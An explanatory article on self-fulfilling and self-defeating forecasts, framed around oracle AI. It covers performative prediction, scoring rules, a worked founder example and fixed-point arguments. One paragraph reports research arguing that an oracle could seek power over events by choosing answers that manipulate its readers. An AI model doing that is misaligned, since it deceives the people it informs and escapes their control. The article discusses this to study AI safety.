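# Self-fulfilling forecasts from oracle AI: how predicting failure can cause it

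## What a self-fulfilling forecast is, and what an oracle AI is

A self-fulfilling forecast is one that comes true at least partly because somebody announced it. In an example from *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, an AI forecasts that a company will make no profit. The owner takes this as a sign of some disaster ahead and gives up, so the company folds and makes no profit. Social scientists have written about such forecasts for about a century, mostly with human forecasters in mind. The topic extended to AI when researchers began to propose oracle AI, a kind of system that only answers questions, as a safer alternative to systems that act. An oracle's answers can still affect events, because the hearer (the person or group that receives the forecast) can act on them.

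People also use the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the worry that AI models will learn bad behaviour from training texts that predict it. That is a separate subject from how someone who hears a forecast acts on it.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He described "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, where the new behaviour "makes the originally false conception come true". His example is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money before it is too late, and their withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Merton stresses that the bank was sound at the start and would have lasted for many years without the rumour.

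In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs describes how a bank run develops. The first depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. The second sees that withdrawal, comes to the same belief and withdraws too, so the third has two withdrawals as evidence. Each step makes the belief more credible and the bank's failure more likely. No depositor has to be foolish for this to happen, since withdrawing is sensible once enough others are doing it.

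Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet. Publishing the date of the comet's return doesn't change its orbit, but a forecast about a bank becomes part of the bank's situation because depositors can read it.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, which Biggs found too strict. His example is police who attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and so provoke it. There may be no good way to tell whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, so Biggs asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If the crowd would have gone home had the police held back, the belief was at least arbitrary, even if nobody can show that it was false. This test suits probability forecasts well, because a forecast like "Your company has a 70% chance of failing" is seldom plainly false when it is made, yet it can still change what happens.

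Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved misread the causation and think the belief merely reflected how things already stood. This condition is too strict for an AI's forecasts, because a founder may know that a gloomy forecast is scaring off her investors and still lose them. But the misreading is common, and it causes further harm. Merton pointed out that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the beginning.

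A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that announcing it makes the forecast outcome less likely. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. In the Book of Jonah, for example, the prophet announces that the city of Nineveh will fall in forty days. The inhabitants believe him and repent, and God spares the city. Digital services produce both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts every day. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

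The same forecast can cause failure or help prevent it, depending on how the hearer responds. In one of Merton's examples, a student is convinced that he will fail an exam, spends his time worrying instead of studying, and fails. Another student might hear the same prediction from a teacher, get scared, study every evening and pass. Explaining when a forecast of failure causes failure therefore largely means explaining how hearers respond to it.

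### Oracle AI

The idea of an AI that only answers questions, called an oracle AI, is older than today's language models. LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Re: Passive AI* (Bostrom, 2005), a mailing-list message, presents an early case for such a system by comparing two goals a designer might try to specify. One is to remake the world in accordance with what humanity would want if it had thought things through. The other is to find the most accurate answer to a question within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. Bostrom thought the second goal looked much easier to specify. A very capable oracle would also have a practical use. Before anyone launched an AI with the power to transform the world directly, people could ask the oracle what would happen if they took various steps.

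Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the proposal at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They started from the premise that AI might well surpass human intelligence, and that such a system with flawed goals would have great power to direct the future. Making an AI's goals safe had proved harder than expected. An oracle seemed to avoid part of the problem because it would not act in the world "except by answering questions". They found that even this narrow approach raised considerable difficulties, and they reviewed various methods of controlling an oracle.

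Much of the difficulty lies in the word "except". Bostrom's 2005 message was a reply to Michael Wilson, who had argued that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it reshape the world "using you as intermediary". Bostrom answered that the right to ask would have to be limited, and that an unwise asker without an oracle might build something worse. This is a fair reply about dangerous questions, but it helps less with harmless questions that have influential answers, such as the owner's question about next year's profit.

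Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) put the danger more strongly in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, arguing that most oracles would have a motive to seek more power over events and could pursue it by choosing answers that manipulate their readers. Whether a trained predictor would have such a motive is an open question, but a forecast can be self-fulfilling without one. Even if the predictor has no aims, people can act on its forecast in ways that make it true. Rubi and Johannes give a stock market example in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. If a highly trusted oracle predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. They also observe that generative models, which include current language models, can count as a type of oracle. On that view, someone who asks a chatbot whether a business plan will work is already consulting an oracle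 in a loose sense, though perhaps with less trust than in the stock market example.

Researchers are still pursuing the proposal, most visibly in a research programme called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It named self-fulfilling predictions, such as election forecasts that influence the election, as a risk the design must deal with. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026. In July 2026, LawZero and its academic partners published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which holds that a predictor can honestly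 forecast actions and their consequences without choosing its outputs to achieve anything. If that argument succeeds, it removes the worry about the predictor's motives, but people who hear a forecast could still react in ways that make it come true.

### The response function and the baseline

If an oracle announces a probability p for some event, such as the failure of a founder's company, the response function f(p) is the event's actual probability once the forecast is out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term for the rule that turns a published prediction into the outcome it causes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses f similarly, but for the probabilities that the forecaster believes will hold after the announcement. The believed and actual probabilities are equal if the forecaster understands the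 hearers perfectly.

The function f accounts for whether the founder believes the oracle, how hard she works afterwards, and whether her investors hear the forecast, averaging over anything uncertain. For the comet, f is flat because the probability of its return is the same whatever the astronomer announces. For the Last National Bank, f rises because a higher announced chance of collapse leads more depositors to withdraw their money. For Nineveh, f falls, at least where the forecasts are dire enough to frighten people. Biggs's test, whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, amounts to checking whether f is flat.

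The baseline is the probability of the event if nobody gives a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace a version of this idea to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which cannot alter events, from public ones, which can. A correct private prediction equals the baseline. Once the forecaster publishes a forecast p, the relevant probability is f(p), which may differ from the baseline. Even if the forecaster publishes the baseline b, f(b) need not equal b, because a founder who hears her true odds may behave differently from one who hears no forecast.

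A forecaster can estimate the baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody used the forecast, or try to give a forecast that will still be right after people have heard it. Which is better depends on what the forecast is for. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon be back after discharge. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe how a high-risk prediction can trigger extra follow-up care, which then prevents the return. The prediction turns out to be wrong, but that isn't a problem. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes the general point about models that monitor intensive-care patients or flag customers who are about to leave. These models are meant to prompt action that stops their predictions from coming true, so the risk they estimate is best understood as the baseline. A founder who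 asks "Will my company fail?" has not made clear which kind of forecast she wants, and she may not have noticed that the two can differ.

In machine learning, prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts is called performative prediction. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), and the adjective from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that aim to bring something about rather than describe it. The field had mostly ignored the effect. Its standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that the model cannot change, but a bank's lending model breaks this assumption. As Fybish and Susnjak describe it, the model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments can cause the default.

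The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, when he argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Whether he was right depends on the shape of f.

### Grading a forecast

If an event with a forecast of 60% happens, that single outcome does not show whether the forecast was good. But a grader can still encourage a forecaster, human or machine, to report probabilities honestly by using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the forecaster expects the best score by reporting exactly what she believes, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

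The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is a loss, so lower is better.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.6, whatever anyone says about it. A forecaster who reports 0.6 has a loss of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. The first occurs six times in ten and the second four times in ten, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecaster who hedges and reports 0.5 loses 0.25 either way. Exaggerating to 0.7 also gives 0.25 on average, and announcing certainty gives 0.40. Honesty wins, and a line of algebra shows that it always does. If the true chance is q and the report is p,

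expected loss = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when the event has an even chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is the penalty for reporting anything other than the true probability, and it is zero only when p = q.

Proper scoring rules are an obvious choice for training an oracle AI, and developers already use one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the standard training loss for large language models is the negative of the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper. They also note that earlier work on these rules assumed that predictions don't affect the predicted events. The calculation above made the same assumption by holding the true chance at 0.6 for every possible report. If people respond to the forecast, the true chance is f(p), so a forecaster who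 changes the report also changes the chance.

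## How a forecast of failure lowers effort and brings failure about

In Merton's example, depositors ruined a sound bank by withdrawing their money. A sound company can likewise fail because one person stops working on it, and a forecast from a trusted oracle may be enough to make her stop. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, described such a case in 2019, in which a company's owner gives up when an AI forecasts no profit.

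A company is worth a million dollars and earns a hundred thousand a year in profit. An AI forecasts zero profit for next year and gives no reason, so the owner assumes further work is useless and either goes home or starts a different business.

In a happier version, the AI predicts ten million dollars, ten times what the company is worth. The owner thinks something strange must be going on and searches the company's projects for one that could earn that much. Most are safe and dull, but one is an enormous gamble. The owner cancels the others and puts all the money into the gamble, which succeeds because it finally has enough funding. In both versions, the owner receives only a number, guesses what must be true for the number to be right, and acts on that guess.

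Armstrong did not think most forecasts have effects this large. Donors can't give more than they have, whatever anyone predicts. When a forecast does change an outcome, as sometimes happens in politics, the outcome was usually close to begin with. The effect becomes large when a forecast makes the hearer change course altogether, for example by closing a company.

### From the answer to the failure

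The owner trusts the AI and so believes its forecast of zero is roughly right. Since the company has been making money, the owner infers an obstacle that nobody there has noticed. The AI gave only a number, and the obstacle need not exist. But an obstacle that size would cancel out another year of hard work, so the owner expects to gain less from working. The owner then works less, or stops, and a company that depended on that work fails.

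A forecast of failure lowers effort only if the person who receives it trusts it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that such cases depend essentially on how people react once they believe a prediction. In a contrasting example, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors think the topic will interest their readers, so they report on the prediction, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. The prediction comes true because the scientist published it, but no editor has to believe it. The company owner, however, would have gone back to work if they had thought the AI was a toy.

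The last step, from less effort to failure, doesn't always follow either, because giving up causes failure only where effort was preventing it. Harel quotes a 1963 example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch much of their land to other uses, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise a little. Like the company owner, the growers cut back because they expected a poor return. But planting wheat would have caused the glut, whereas the owner's work kept the company alive.

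A forecast of failure can lead to failure through ordinary human reasoning. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that people often abandon difficult goals because they have lost confidence that trying will work, rather than because they have run out of willpower. A graduate student who gets repeated journal rejections finds them painful, but she also treats them as evidence that she lacks ability. Quitting on such evidence can be rational. Most people have several decent options, so when their favorite becomes less likely to succeed, another can become the better choice, even if they still value the favorite most. Losing confidence can also change what people want, as when the student decides that scholarship was never worth much.

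Unlike a student's rejection letter, an oracle's forecast may already take into account how the hearer will react to it, which makes the forecast easy to misread.

### The founder example

Suppose a founder has to decide whether to put another year into her company. Success would pay her 10, in some convenient unit, and a year's work would cost her 3 in lost salary and strain. If she works, the company has a 0.6 chance of success. If she quits, the chance is 0.05, because a buyer might still turn up for the product. Her expected payoffs are

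working: 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3

quitting: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

She would do much better to work, but she doesn't know that her chance of success if she works is 0.6. She asks an oracle, "Will my company succeed?", and takes the answer, p, to be that chance. She then values working at 10p − 3, which is more than the 0.5 she expects from quitting only if p is above 0.35.

If the oracle predicts a 5% chance of success, she expects to lose 2.5 by working, so she quits. Her company's chance is then 5%, as forecast. If the oracle predicts 60%, working looks worthwhile, so she works and the chance is 60%, again matching the forecast. With success as the event, the response function gives f(0.05) = 0.05 and f(0.6) = 0.6.

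The market, the product and the founder's abilities are the same in both cases, and the oracle could have given either answer and been correct. But the founder can expect 3 after hearing "60%" and only 0.5 after hearing "5%".

The 0.35 threshold depends on what else she could do. If quitting also freed her to take a job worth 2 to her, quitting would be worth 2.5, and she would work only if p were above 0.55. This illustrates Morton and Paul's point about decent alternatives. A forecast of 50% would make her quit, although she would have kept working if she had no other job to take.

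### What the founder gets wrong

The founder makes one mistake. The oracle forecast what will happen, and she took this as a forecast of what will happen if she tries. The two come apart because the oracle has to predict her decision as well as the market. If w is the probability that she works after hearing the answer, then

chance of success = w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.05.

When the oracle answers "5%", she quits, so w is 0 and the 0.6 drops out of the sum. The answer would have been just as accurate whatever chance hard work had given her, even 99%, so she can't learn from it what she wanted to know, which was what her work could achieve.

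It is easy to misread an oracle's forecast for a project as the odds of success if the project goes ahead, because people usually discuss odds that way. When a surgeon puts the odds of a full recovery at 80%, the patient correctly assumes that this means after the operation. But if an oracle answers the literal question, its forecast is conditional on the project going ahead only if the question says so. One proposed remedy is to ask about each action separately.

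The trap also depends on her not knowing how much her work would improve her chances. A founder who already knew that working gave her a 0.6 chance would hear "5%", calculate that working was still worth 3, and carry on. Her chance would then be 60% and the forecast would be wrong. She might conclude that the oracle had expected her to quit, but an oracle that correctly predicted her response would not have said "5%". That forecast can therefore be accurate only for a founder who is unsure what her work can achieve, and such founders unfortunately have the most reason to ask.

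### Investors and staff

Knowing her odds protects the founder from misreading the forecast, but other people can still act on it. Suppose the oracle's "5%" reaches her investors, who decline to put in more money. Her best engineer hears it and accepts another offer, and a supplier asks for payment in advance. Without the new money and the engineer, working might give her only a 0.15 chance of success. Working is then worth 0.15 × 10 − 3 = −1.5, and she would be right to quit.

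In this version the founder makes no mistake. The obstacle that the company owner only imagined now exists, because other people believed in it. They may not have made much of a mistake either. As in the bank run, leaving is sensible for anyone who expects the others to leave. Explaining to the founder what the forecast means would therefore not be enough. Everyone whose support she needs would also have to understand it and expect the others to understand it.

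Company auditors issue forecasts of this kind. When they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business, they add a warning, called a going-concern modification, to their report on its accounts, which lenders and customers can read. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* compared financially distressed firms with and without such a warning. Those with warnings were more likely to declare bankruptcy, and the paper reports this as confirmation of a self-fulfilling effect.

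We can't tell from this comparison whether the warnings caused bankruptcies, because auditors see a company's books and presumably warn about the firms in the worst shape. Those firms would have gone bankrupt more often than others even if nobody had read the warnings. The study also found that the effect was stronger around the corporate governance crisis that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, but no stronger in the global financial crisis. Perhaps readers reacted more sharply to auditors' warnings when accounting was in the news. Auditors may also have changed which firms they warned about, which could produce the same pattern.

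### When quitting is the right response

Sometimes the obstacle is real. Suppose a much larger company is about to give away a product like the founder's, so that her chance of success is 0.05 even if she works. Working would then be worth 0.05 × 10 − 3 = −2.5, while quitting is still worth 0.5. If the oracle answers "5%" and she quits, that leaves her 3 better off than working would. The answer, her decision and her company's 5% chance are all the same as before, but this time the forecast helps her.

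Quitting because of the 5% forecast therefore gains her 3 if there is a real obstacle and loses her 2.5 if there isn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of an obstacle is about 45% (2.5 divided by 5.5), so she should quit above that and work below it. To decide, she needs to know how much the forecast should raise her estimate of that probability.

That depends on how the oracle chooses between accurate answers. Suppose 100 founders like her would all quit if they heard "5%" and work if they heard "60%", and twenty of them face a real obstacle. Only "5%" is accurate for those twenty. For the other eighty, either answer would be accurate, so the oracle's design determines which one they get.

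If the oracle gives "60%" whenever that would be accurate, only the twenty blocked founders hear "5%", and all twenty are right to quit. If it always gives "5%", all 100 founders hear it and learn nothing about obstacles from it. If it gives each answer to half of the other eighty, sixty founders hear "5%", and twenty of them are blocked, so the probability of an obstacle is one in three, below the 45% mark. An adviser who knew how this oracle worked would tell any of these sixty founders to ignore it and keep going, even though its forecasts are accurate for all 100.

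To work this out, a founder would have to know whether the oracle tends to predict failure when a prediction of success would also come true. She can't learn that from its reputation for accuracy.

### When the same news raises effort

Bad news can also make people work harder, as it did in Nineveh. Whether it does depends largely on what they think the forecast assumes about their effort. Suppose the founder has been coasting because she believes her company will do well without special effort. The 5% forecast gives her a reason to start working if she thinks it assumes she will keep coasting, but a reason to give up if she thinks it applies however hard she tries.

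She is more likely to take the first reading if the oracle names a cause she can fix. Suppose it adds that the company will fail because its biggest customer is about to leave over late deliveries. She now knows what to fix. If fixing the deliveries takes an extra 1 unit of effort and brings her chance of success back up to 0.6, working is worth 6 − 4 = 2, still well above the 0.5 from quitting.

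She also needs time to act. Jonah's listeners had forty days, but if the customer has already signed a contract with a rival, knowing the cause only makes the forecast more discouraging.

A high cost of failure also helps, but less reliably than one might expect. Suppose the founder has personally guaranteed a loan, so that failure would cost her an additional 20. She would now work at any p above 0.15, rather than 0.35. After a forecast of 20%, she would therefore keep working, whereas she would have quit without the loan.

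However, the loan doesn't change how she responds to a forecast of 5%. She knows her chance is 5% if she quits, and she believes working won't improve it. Working would therefore leave her 3 worse off with nothing gained, whether failure meant a loss of 20 or 2,000. Raising the stakes makes people try harder only if they think trying will change the odds. A forecast meant to frighten someone into action may do the opposite if it is so dire that effort seems useless.

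### Evidence about one's own future effort

The oracle is partly forecasting the founder's own behaviour. Suppose she realises that "5%" means she is going to quit. She could treat this as a fact about her future, like a forecast of rain, and plan around it. Or she could reply that whether she quits is her decision, and that nobody else's prediction settles it. The philosopher Berislav Marušić has given the fullest defence of this reply, notably in his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015).

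In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) imagines someone who decides to quit smoking after reading that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often eight to ten. If she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence. But if she believes she will probably fail, her decision doesn't look serious, because she can't sincerely tell her family that she has stopped, and it is hard to see why she would move her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section.

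Marušić answers that evidence should not settle the question when the action is up to her, meaning that she can fail only by ceasing to try. She should then decide what she will do by asking whether the action is worth doing, and on that basis she may believe that she will do it.

A person can treat statistics about failure as information about how difficult a task will be, without treating them as a prediction, as Marušić explained to Marshall in *evidence agency and bad faith*. For example, a runner wants to enter a marathon that allocates places by lottery. She has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. She can't control the lottery, so she has to make her plans conditional on winning a place. But she can't sensibly decide to run on condition that she runs. Her 20% chance of dropping out is a reason to train hard and to expect to need resolve.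 Treating whether she drops out as something she can only wait to discover would be close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, which here means denying one's own freedom.

An oracle asked whether the runner will run the marathon would multiply the two chances and answer "64%". That number combines a lottery she can't influence with a choice that is hers. The founder's "5%" similarly combines what the market will do if she works with whether she will work. On Marušić's view, she may set aside the prediction about whether she will work, but the argument doesn't justify setting aside the forecast about the market, because her resolve can't make customers want the product.

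Morton and Paul think this makes the argument of little use for most hard projects. They think a person deciding whether to persevere mainly needs to know, "Will continued effort be enough?" A student starting a doctorate doesn't know whether she can finish it simply by continuing to try, and each setback is evidence about this. She has to find out whether success is up to her before Marušić's argument can apply, so examining the evidence isn't bad faith. The same is true of a founder, whose company can fail even if she works as hard as she can.

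Morton and Paul give a more modest defence of persistence. Evidence about a long project is often inconclusive, so reasonable people can differ over how much they need before they change their minds. Someone committed to a goal may ask for more than an impartial observer would. By this standard, the founder could reasonably refuse to close her company over a single forecast, but she couldn't keep refusing regardless of the evidence. Morton and Paul say that some perseverance rests on delusion. They also think that people living in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better to respond quickly to bad news.

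Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, replies by comparing a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a top journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Their odds might be similar, yet only the student's persistence seems reasonable. Marušić explains that the student's efforts affect the result, while the gambler's do not. Even if success isn't entirely up to a person, she may see her prospects differently from a bookmaker to the extent that they depend on her. The argument applies to the founder only to the extent that her work affects the outcome, and she was asking the oracle how much it does.

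Rioux, in *Hope*, doubts that people need to believe they will succeed in order to make a serious attempt. In Rioux's example, Betsy decides to run a marathon despite a poor record with exercise. She thinks her chances are low and doesn't believe she will manage it, but she hopes to. Because she focuses on the possibility of success, she looks for ways to avoid her old mistakes, such as finding a running partner and hiring a coach, so her decision seems sincere. If Rioux is right, a founder can accept a gloomy forecast as accurate and still work seriously, provided the work is worth doing.

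The disagreement matters in practice when a founder has a record of giving up. Suppose she has only a 40% chance of finishing the year if she starts it, and if she drops out halfway, she will have spent 2 and be left with the 5% chance. Finishing is worth 3 and dropping out is worth −1.5, so starting is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 she would get by quitting today. She shouldn't start if she treats her record as a prediction, but she may well start if she treats it only as a sign of difficulty, since finishing is worth 3.

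If only money matters, the prediction seems the better guide, because founders with that record who start anyway will do worse on average than those who don't. But she may be able to make that record less relevant. If taking on a co-founder raised her chance of finishing to 70%, starting would be worth 1.65, minus whatever the co-founder cost her. Marušić would recommend taking on a co-founder as a response to difficulty, and someone who goes strictly by the odds would recommend it because it improves her odds.

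A string of abandoned companies is evidence that she will quit, whatever she thinks of the oracle. A forecast that she will quit because she has heard the forecast is a different kind of evidence, since it is accurate only if she acts on it. She can therefore disregard it as a reason for quitting without taking a side in the dispute about belief and freedom. But the oracle may have answered "5%" because of something in the market, which she can't disregard, and she can't tell from the number alone whether it reflects the market or her reaction to the forecast.

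## When a forecast stays true after it is announced

The founder's oracle could have answered "5%" or "60%", and either number would still have been correct after she heard it and reacted. Both forecasts are self-consistent. A forecast p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that the event has probability p after people hear the forecast and respond to it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. On a graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the self-consistent forecasts lie where the curve of f meets the diagonal.

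A forecast can be self-consistent without affecting the outcome. The curve for Halley's comet is flat because announcing a forecast doesn't change the comet's chance of returning, but it still meets the diagonal once, at that chance. Oesterheld and colleagues call any fixed point "self-fulfilling", which would include the comet forecast. It is clearer to keep that word for forecasts that influence the outcome.

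A forecast can also be self-fulfilling without being self-consistent. Patomäki, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, gives the example of a credible forecast that inflation will rise. Workers demand higher wages and companies raise their prices, so inflation rises. If the forecast was only about the direction of change, these reactions make it more likely to be right. If it was an exact number, such as 4%, they may push inflation past it to, say, 6%, and the forecast is then wrong even though it helped to cause the inflation. To get the number right, the forecaster has to allow for the reactions in advance, making what Patomäki calls a "compensated" prediction.

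### Whether a self-consistent forecast exists

Economists argued for decades about whether a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Morgenstern thought this was impossible. He had spent time at Harvard, where a forecasting service published curves that were supposed to show the pattern of the business cycle. *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) recounts that he thought the economy too complex for such patterns. He also objected that a public forecast can defeat itself. Better data could not solve this problem, because when a forecaster corrects for people's reactions, people can react to the corrected forecast too.

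Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes is on a train to Dover and expects Moriarty to follow him there, so he gets off early, at Canterbury. If Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have gone to Canterbury, and Holmes should have stayed on the train. Neither man can decide where to go by thinking one step further, because the other can do the same.

The worry was partly that announcing a forecast can change the result, so that a false theory passes its test or a correct one fails. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) counts the philosopher Karl Popper among those who saw this as a methodological problem.

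Two papers published in 1954 answered Morgenstern's objection. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered a commodity market where suppliers base their production partly on a published price forecast, so the forecast affects the price. They proved that some forecast will still equal the price it leads to, if prices stay within limits and a small change in the forecast never makes the price jump. Herbert Simon proved the same for election polls that influence the election.

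For a single probability, the proof is short. It starts with f(p) − p, the resulting probability minus the announced one.

If the oracle announces 0, the resulting probability can't be lower than 0, so the gap is zero or positive.

If the oracle announces 1, the resulting probability can't be higher than 1, so the gap is zero or negative.

If f is continuous, the gap has no jumps as the announcement p moves from 0 to 1, so it can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Where the gap is zero, f(p) = p.

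The argument also applies to self-defeating forecasts. Even if every warning makes people more careful, at least one announced risk will equal the risk that remains after people hear it. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used.

The argument fails without continuity. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that Holmes will go on to Dover, and both he and Moriarty read it. If the number is 50% or more, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off at Canterbury, so the true probability is 0. If it is below 50%, Moriarty goes to Canterbury and Holmes stays on the train, so the true probability is 1. Any number the newspaper prints is wrong, because the curve jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and never touches the diagonal.

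Jumps like this are most likely when a forecast depends on one or two people with a sharp cut-off. A large crowd usually smooths them out, because one depositor withdraws at an announced risk of 20% and another only at 40%. The forecaster's own uncertainty has the same effect. If the newspaper isn't sure how high the number must be before Moriarty bets on Dover, the probability it assigns falls gradually and crosses the diagonal. A self-consistent forecast can still exist when there is a jump. The founder's response jumps at 0.35, where she switches from quitting to working, yet there are two self-consistent forecasts in her case.

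Votes come in whole numbers, so an election result can't respond smoothly to a forecast. This matters little if each extra vote in the forecast changes the result by at most one vote, because the best forecast is then at most one vote off. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty and found a more serious limit. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

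As Palacio-Vera points out, a forecaster who publishes a prediction needs to know how people will react to it, including how far they will believe it. Each level of belief gives a different correct forecast, so a forecaster who underestimates her own reputation will get the number wrong even if she understands the market perfectly. In a 1964 study of farm prices by Rothschild, which Palacio-Vera cites, prices settle down if the public forecast is exactly right and never reach equilibrium if it is even slightly wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". Their conclusion implies that someone who can work out what would happen if the forecast stayed secret should also be able to find one that stays true once published.

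Perdomo has since shown that a forecaster who doesn't know f in advance can learn from experience by announcing forecasts, seeing what happens and adjusting. The forecaster's typical error shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. The method works even where f jumps, because the forecaster can choose at random between several forecasts.

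In the Holmes case, the newspaper could toss a coin each time to decide between printing 49% and 51%. Holmes would go to Dover after every "49%" and never after "51%". Over many journeys he would go to Dover half the time, and the printed numbers would average 50%. The forecasts would therefore pass any check that can't distinguish 49% from 51%. But anyone who can tell the two apart could predict Holmes perfectly by betting against the newspaper. The forecasts are nearly useless to Moriarty, yet they pass the test set by the 1954 papers, which required only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average.

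### How many there are, and which ones attract

If f is continuous and its slope is always below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. If there were two, say 0.2 and 0.7, the resulting probability would rise by 0.5 when the announced one rose by 0.5, which is an average slope of 1. For example, if each extra percentage point in the forecast makes a founder's company half a point more likely to succeed, only one forecast is correct, although announcing a different one would still change her prospects.

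With a steeper response there can be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second part is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those are the three self-consistent forecasts. If the newspaper announces a 10% risk, most depositors stay calm and the risk is 10%. If the newspaper announces a 90% risk, enough depositors withdraw to make the risk 90%.

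The three differ in what happens when a forecast is slightly off. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. Each month, it sets its new forecast to the frequency of runs that followed the last one, so p becomes f(p). This is a simple version of retraining a model on fresh data. The table shows the results from two starting points.

| Month | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
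| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

Forecasts that start below 0.6, such as at 0.5, approach 0.1, and those that start above 0.6, such as at 0.7, approach 0.9. The slope of f at each crossing determines whether nearby forecasts move toward it or away from it. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so an error of one percentage point shrinks to about 0.4 of a point by the next month. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so the same error grows to more than 1.2 points. A forecast of exactly 0.6 would be correct indefinitely, but the newspaper would be unlikely to stay there, because any small error would grow from month to month.

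Correcting forecasts to make them more accurate can lead to a bad one. A newspaper that began with a forecast of 0.61 would drift up to 0.9 as it corrected its mistakes in good faith. Its forecasts would then be accurate, but nine in ten banks would suffer runs. The newspaper couldn't tell from its data that a forecast of 0.1 would have been just as accurate and would have prevented most of those runs.

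Palacio-Vera connects the shape of the response to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it. With enough trackers, f can rise steeply and cross the diagonal several times. If everyone is a hermit, f falls and, if it has no jumps, can cross the diagonal only once, however steep it is.

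However, the newspaper's method of updating may not reach that crossing. Suppose a traffic service announces a 30% chance that a road will jam. Many drivers then choose that road, and the chance rises to 70%. The next day the service announces 70%, drivers stay away, and the chance falls to 30%. If the response is always f(p) = 1 − p, the service will alternate between the two numbers forever, although a forecast of 50% would be right every day. A service that moved its forecast only halfway towards the latest result would reach 50% in one step.

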